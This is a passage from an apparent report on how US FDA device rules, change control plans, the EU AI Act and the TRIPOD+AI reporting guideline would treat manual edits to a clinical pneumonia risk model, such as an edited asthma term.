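It is less clear whether FDA would regulate the pneumonia model as a device. FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from ordinary measurements for a clinician to consider, but it does if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. An algorithm that advises whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre also counts as a device. A pneumonia model uses ordinary findings to predict death over a period longer than 24 hours, but an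 emergency doctor has to act on the prediction quickly. FDA considers that clinicians making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure makes people more likely to over-rely on software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, what data they used, and how it performed. The guidance does not mention relationships changed by hand. Describing only the training data would mislead a doctor about an edited asthma term, so the safest reading is that developers should disclose the edit. Readable curves may help to meet the condition but don't guarantee it.

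### American rules on changing a device

If the model is a medical device already on the market, the manufacturer generally needs a new submission to FDA for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The asthma edit would probably need one, since it changes who goes to hospital. For smaller changes, the manufacturer must keep its own documentation.

A manufacturer can avoid repeated submissions by getting approval for future changes in advance. The current FDA guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a December 2024 version. Such a plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, that the guidance also includes a flowchart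 and covers when a change still needs a new submission.

FDA's 2024 version applied both to models that update themselves and to changes made "manually", meaning with steps that require human input, review or decisions. A clinician's edit seems to fit that definition. But the recommended testing plan had sections on data management and retraining, and an edit involves no retraining, so it is unclear how much of the plan a manufacturer would have to adapt.

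Timing is a bigger obstacle. A manufacturer could plan to flatten any curve beyond the last value that has 100 patients, because it can describe that rule before finding a fault. But it could hardly have planned the asthma edit before someone noticed the pattern.

The plan must also set criteria in advance for accepting a change. A criterion that accuracy must not fall would have blocked the asthma edit in the example and allowed the blood pressure edit. A better criterion would limit how many patients a change may move from hospital to home, and require a review of their cases. FDA's 2024 version also recommended test data that are independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. Such data protect against patterns specific to one site, but not against a pattern that all the sites share.

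### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include medical-device software that needs an outside assessment under device law, and certain listed uses, such as triage of emergency patients. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product law, such as the medical-device software. In the meantime, a manufacturer may already need approval under the EU's existing medical-device rules for a change that affects safety.

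Under the Act, the provider (usually the developer) must manage risks, examine the data for bias, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that people can oversee it. An edit made before release would be part of development, and the provider would have to document it along with other design choices.

An edit made after release requires a new assessment if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A hospital that makes a substantial modification to a model it bought takes on the provider's duties, so a clinician who redraws a curve in such a model could create legal obligations for the hospital.

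The Act doesn't specifically address learned relationships changed by hand. It requires both an appropriate level of accuracy and measures against bias, but the asthma edit lowers measured accuracy to remove a dangerous distortion. A provider could argue that accuracy should be judged against the model's intended purpose, deciding whom to admit. However, the Act gives no method for measuring that when nobody knows what risk patients would face at home.

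### Reporting an edit under TRIPOD+AI

TRIPOD+AI, the guideline by Collins and colleagues, lists what researchers should report about a prediction model. This includes all the steps in building the model, enough detail for others to use it, performance in key subgroups with margins of error, and any updates made to the model after evaluation. The guideline doesn't cover how to approve a model or judge whether an edit is justified.

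An edit made during development belongs with the model-building steps in a report. An edit made after testing fits best under updating, though imperfectly, because the guideline's example of updating is recalibration, which estimates new values from data. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing the original and edited curves and testing both versions of the model on the same patients.

Teams can also announce their plans before they start. Hegselmann and colleagues registered their study online in advance and disclosed two departures from the plan, including predicting readmission within three days instead of seven. A team could likewise register its reasons for removing a curve, which would make it harder to invent a medical justification after seeing which edits improved the score.
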